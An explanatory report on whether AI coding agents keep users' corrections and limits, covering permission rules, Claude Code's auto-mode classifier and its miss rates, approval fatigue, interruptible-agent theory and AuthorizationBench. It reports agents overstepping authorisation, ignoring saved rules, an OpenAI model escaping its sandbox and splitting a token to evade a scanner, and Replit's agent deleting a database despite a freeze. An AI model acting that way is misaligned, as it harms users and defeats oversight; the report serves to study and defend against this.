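The agents failed almost half the checks even when they were given every rule. Some repeated the rule in their plan and then didn't follow it. Others treated it as less important than finishing the task. The cases all come from one person over about two months. The researchers kept only preferences that had caused trouble repeatedly, so agents probably do better with corrections that people need to make only once.

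Zhou and colleagues' system, TellOnce, turns each lasting correction into a rule with a scope, such as "only in this project". Where possible, it adds a check that can reject an action or request a revision. The researchers let simulated users correct agents on one set of tasks, then froze the rules and tested the agents on new tasks without further corrections. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol broke at least one preference in 100% of rounds without memory, 93% with Mem0 and 39% with TellOnce. On a travel-planning benchmark, the figures were 56%, 48% and 13%. Supplying the selected rules as plain text alone lowered the travel-planning rate to 14%.

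The designers tested their own system on simulated people, and 39% is still high for corrections the user has already made. But the results agree with the other evidence on memory. Saving a correction keeps it available for much longer, and a check makes the agent more likely to act on it.

A user tired of questions might also save a note meant to give the agent more freedom, such as "run the tests without asking me". The model may then stop asking in the chat, but the note doesn't control the approval prompt, which comes from the program.

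### Permission rules and the ease of saying yes

Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule. An *allow* rule lets the agent use a tool without approval, an *ask* rule requires it to get approval first, and a *deny* rule blocks the tool. According to Anthropic's guide to permissions, the program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first that matches. For example, if a developer allows all commands for the version-control tool Git but denies the one that uploads code, the agent can save changes locally but can't upload them with that command.

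The program enforces these rules, so they still apply after compaction, whether or not they remain in the model's context. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, a deny rule applies even in the mode that bypasses approval prompts. Adding a deny rule is the most dependable way for an individual user to narrow the agent's scope after a bad experience, provided the rule covers every command that has the unwanted effect.

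The approval prompt makes it easier to expand an agent's permissions than to restrict them. When a person answers "Yes, and don't ask again" to a shell command, the program saves an allow rule that applies to all future sessions in that repository, according to Anthropic. An approval to edit files lasts only until the session ends. A plain refusal stops only one call, and the person has to write a deny rule to make it permanent. Someone who approves and refuses equally often could therefore give the agent steadily more freedom.

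Many users already let agents do a lot without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. Most of these rules seem to be very broad. For example, a rule that permits any Python program permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all approval prompts bypassed.

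### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with an automated check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that match the user's narrow allow rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead, because the user can review them through version control.
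3. A *classifier*, a language model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, checks everything else, including shell commands and requests to websites.

The levels resemble the classes in *Revisable by Design*, since the check concentrates on actions that people would find hard to undo.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could persuade the classifier to allow a dangerous command, and tool outputs because they may contain hostile instructions. A quick first stage flags anything suspicious, and a second stage reasons about the flagged actions before deciding whether to block them. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. If the agent is blocked three times in a row or twenty times in a session, the person decides instead.

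A correction typed in the chat can affect the check because the classifier reads the user's messages to determine what the user has authorised. But if the classifier receives only the compacted conversation, both it and the agent may lose the correction, a risk that a deny rule avoids.

Anthropic published these error rates for an earlier version of the classifier:

| | First stage only | Both stages |
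|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 tool calls by employees) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data missed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An *overeager* action is one where the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised, for example by using a login it happened to find. The second stage makes auto mode much less annoying, but also makes it miss more than twice as many overeager actions. With 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It may also be higher than the measured rate, because Anthropic adjusted the first stage and compared designs on the same cases.

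In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without mentioning the command that overwrites its history. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier. An earlier approval can therefore mistakenly expand what the agent is allowed to do, even though there is no rule the user could find and delete.

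Anthropic found that auto mode's classifier stopped more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. A research company showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each in the middle of a coding session. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Using both would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. Testers also became less careful, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

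The result supports Mitchell and colleagues' concern that people tire of approving requests. A careful developer would probably do better than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic's engineers accept that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures don't show which mode had the higher rate across all sessions. If the system flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manual ones, the overall rate would be higher in auto mode.

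### Did the agent earn its wider scope?

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. People who had set a different default kept it, and Enterprise customers still had to switch auto mode on. In an update on 22 October, Anthropic extended the default to new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans, starting the following week, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before the change reached them.

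The same default applied to a person in their first week and to one who had spent months correcting the agent. No one's own record of approvals, refusals or interruptions decided the date. For individual users, the change came from the product. Its effect depended on the settings they had before:

| Earlier setting | Effect of auto mode on scope |
|---|---|
| The user approves each command | Widens: most commands no longer need a person's approval |
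| Broad allow rules, such as one for any Python program | Narrows in part: the classifier now checks these commands |
| Approval prompts bypassed | Narrows: the classifier can block actions |
| Deny rules | These still apply |

Anthropic did use users' collective record to justify the change. People approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. The company takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve by reflex. The high rate could also mean that nearly all the commands were harmless, and Anthropic says most probably were. The experiment with planted commands is better evidence that people approve by reflex, because they should have refused every planted command.

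So the case for the new default is partly that people review commands poorly, and the agent did not have to earn it by accepting corrections. An agent that ignored half its users' objections would have received the same default, as long as people kept approving its commands and the classifier caught the dangerous ones.

The change also makes later usage records harder to interpret. Anthropic had found that experienced users let the agent act without approval about twice as often as new users. After August, a new user who never opens the settings also starts in a mode with few approval prompts, so the gap could shrink without any change in how much people trust the agent.

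### What happens if corrections enter training

Pressing the stop key doesn't change a language model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. The agent can learn from the interruption only through its context and saved notes. But a company can later train a new model on records of such sessions, and what that model learns depends on how the training treats the interruptions.

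A program trained by reinforcement learning might learn to avoid situations in which people stop it, because an interruption can reduce its reward. Orseau and Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), before language-model agents existed.

Their example is a robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry in boxes from outside. Suppose indoor work earns 0.6 and outdoor work earns 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person stops the robot and brings it inside, so it earns nothing. The average for outdoor work is then

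$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$$

A robot that takes interruptions into account in its learning learns to stay indoors, where it earns a reward of 0.6. The person only wanted to keep it out of the rain, but the robot also stops fetching boxes on dry days, so its effective scope shrinks more than anyone intended.

Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Two common rules, Sarsa and Q-learning, both estimate the value of an action from the reward it brings, $r$, plus the value of what can follow. With discounting of future rewards left out, they use these estimates:

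$$\text{Sarsa: } r + Q(s', a') \qquad \text{Q-learning: } r + \max_{b} Q(s', b)$$

Here $s'$ is the situation the robot reaches, $a'$ is the action it takes there, and $Q$ is the estimated value of an action in a situation. In Q-learning, $b$ ranges over all the actions available in $s'$.

Suppose going outside earns the robot nothing in itself. Once outside, it can carry boxes, worth 1, or return indoors, worth 0, and half the time an interruption forces it to return. Sarsa uses the action that actually followed, so it values going outside at 0.5. Q-learning uses the best available action, so it values going outside at 1. The interruptions don't change the Q-learning robot's preferences, and it continues to go outside.

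Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning has this property in the long run and that Sarsa gains it with a small change, which replaces the forced action in the learning rule with one the robot would have chosen by itself. The proof requires the training to treat an interruption as an action forced on the robot. The robot must also sometimes get to finish, or it can't learn what outdoor work is worth. The proof also assumes that the stop button works, so it would not have helped Yue.

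Training for language-model agents often scores a whole attempt and strengthens whatever behavior led to a high score. If a company scored every session that a user interrupted as zero, the model might learn to do better work, but it might also learn to choose smaller tasks or to finish risky steps before the user could react.

Leaving interrupted sessions out of the training data would solve the problem in the rain example, because the rain has nothing to do with how well the robot works. But in Anthropic's records of real interruptions, the largest group, about a third, supplied missing context or corrections. A company that discarded those sessions would also discard what the users were trying to teach. It would make more sense to reward the model for following the correction and to ignore the interruption itself.

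The closest developers' published accounts come to this is training models to keep to instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept a model within its limits for longer. The post gives no figures. According to Salle and colleagues, Cursor trains its Composer model to summarise its own work as part of reinforcement learning. But if the reward depended only on finishing the task, this training would do little to make the model keep a user's limits in the summary.

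To improve auto mode, Anthropic tuned the first stage of its classifier on 52 real overeager actions, including some that employees had denied. Those refusals changed the check for everyone who uses it, but did not change the agent's own model. None of these accounts describes a reward that depends on whether users interrupted, so the indoor robot example remains a warning about a possible training method.

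A trained change lasts as long as people use that version of the model, and a user can't delete it the way they can delete a rule. It can also survive compaction. In Chen's experiment, summaries increased violations of company-specific rules by 50 percentage points on average. Violations of widely shared safety rules, such as a ban on disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by 6 points, probably because the models had already learned in training to refuse such requests.

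### When a company pulls back

A company can also narrow an agent's scope for everyone at once. In July 2026, OpenAI said it had paused internal use of a model designed to work alone for long periods. In one test, the model was told to post its results only on the messaging service Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to publish them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then published the results on GitHub. In another case, it split a login token into two pieces to get past a scanner that had blocked it.

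During the pause, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model further. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look harmless by itself. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low severity.

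One of the missed actions may not have been minor. The model ran a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on the machine, which could have included a user's other work. The command did no harm because it timed out.

OpenAI restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. The model again worked for long periods, but it had less freedom than before the pause because a monitor could stop it. OpenAI kept adjusting the monitor to interrupt less often. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company was again strengthening its safeguards in August, after the separate incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

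Replit changed its product after its agent deleted Lemkin's database. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically, had improved its rollback system, and was developing a planning-only mode in which users could discuss changes without risk to their code. With the databases separated, an agent that ignores an instruction during development, as Lemkin's ignored his freeze, should no longer be able to delete live data.

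Lemkin's repeated orders didn't change what the agent could access, but one public disaster led to new limits for all of Replit's customers. OpenAI also acted after a few striking incidents. These two cases suggest, but don't prove, that companies respond more readily to serious, visible failures than to repeated objections from users. A person whose agent makes the same small mistake every day would do better to write a deny rule than to wait for a product change.

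### Whether agents respect limits that nothing enforces

A user's stated limit often has no permission rule to enforce it, either because the user didn't write one or because the product has no rule that fits. AuthorizationBench, the test in which agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, measures what agents do in that situation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, describe its design in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*.

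Each task specifies the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and the actions that would exceed the user's authorisation. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and to consult a forum, which the agent may read but not post to. In the run the researchers describe, the agent exceeded its authority by publishing sensitive code in a reply under the user's name, then completed the task by giving the user the right fix.

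The test environment doesn't block the forbidden action and always leaves an authorised way to finish the task. It also pressures the agent, for example through a colleague's message, an old note in its memory or a planted malicious instruction. Each of the four models attempted every task in three agent programs, at low and high reasoning effort. Another language model judged the results and agreed with a human reviewer on 97 of 100 decisions about whether the agent had overstepped.

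Agents overstepped about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%). In matched tasks, they overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%), so defences against attackers would miss much of the problem. The rate also varied with the program around the model. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two of the agent programs and 19% in the third.

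The overall rate may be an underestimate even for these deliberately tempting tasks, because the judge counted only actions on each task's list. In one run, an agent looking for a sales target searched outside its workspace and read a private finance file. If the task's list had omitted such a step, the judge would have counted the run as clean.

The tasks last at most five minutes, so they don't show whether an agent would remember a limit the next day. When the agent asks a question, a simulated user answers and refuses any proposal that exceeds the agent's authority, which is the closest the tasks come to a correction during a run.

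Agents asked a question before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They took an unauthorised action in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues accounted for the model, the agent program, the reasoning effort and the subject area. But asking may not explain the whole difference, because some tasks may make the limit more obvious, which could lead an agent both to ask and to respect it. An agent could also ask about one thing and exceed its authority on another, which would help explain why some runs with a question still ended in an unauthorised action.
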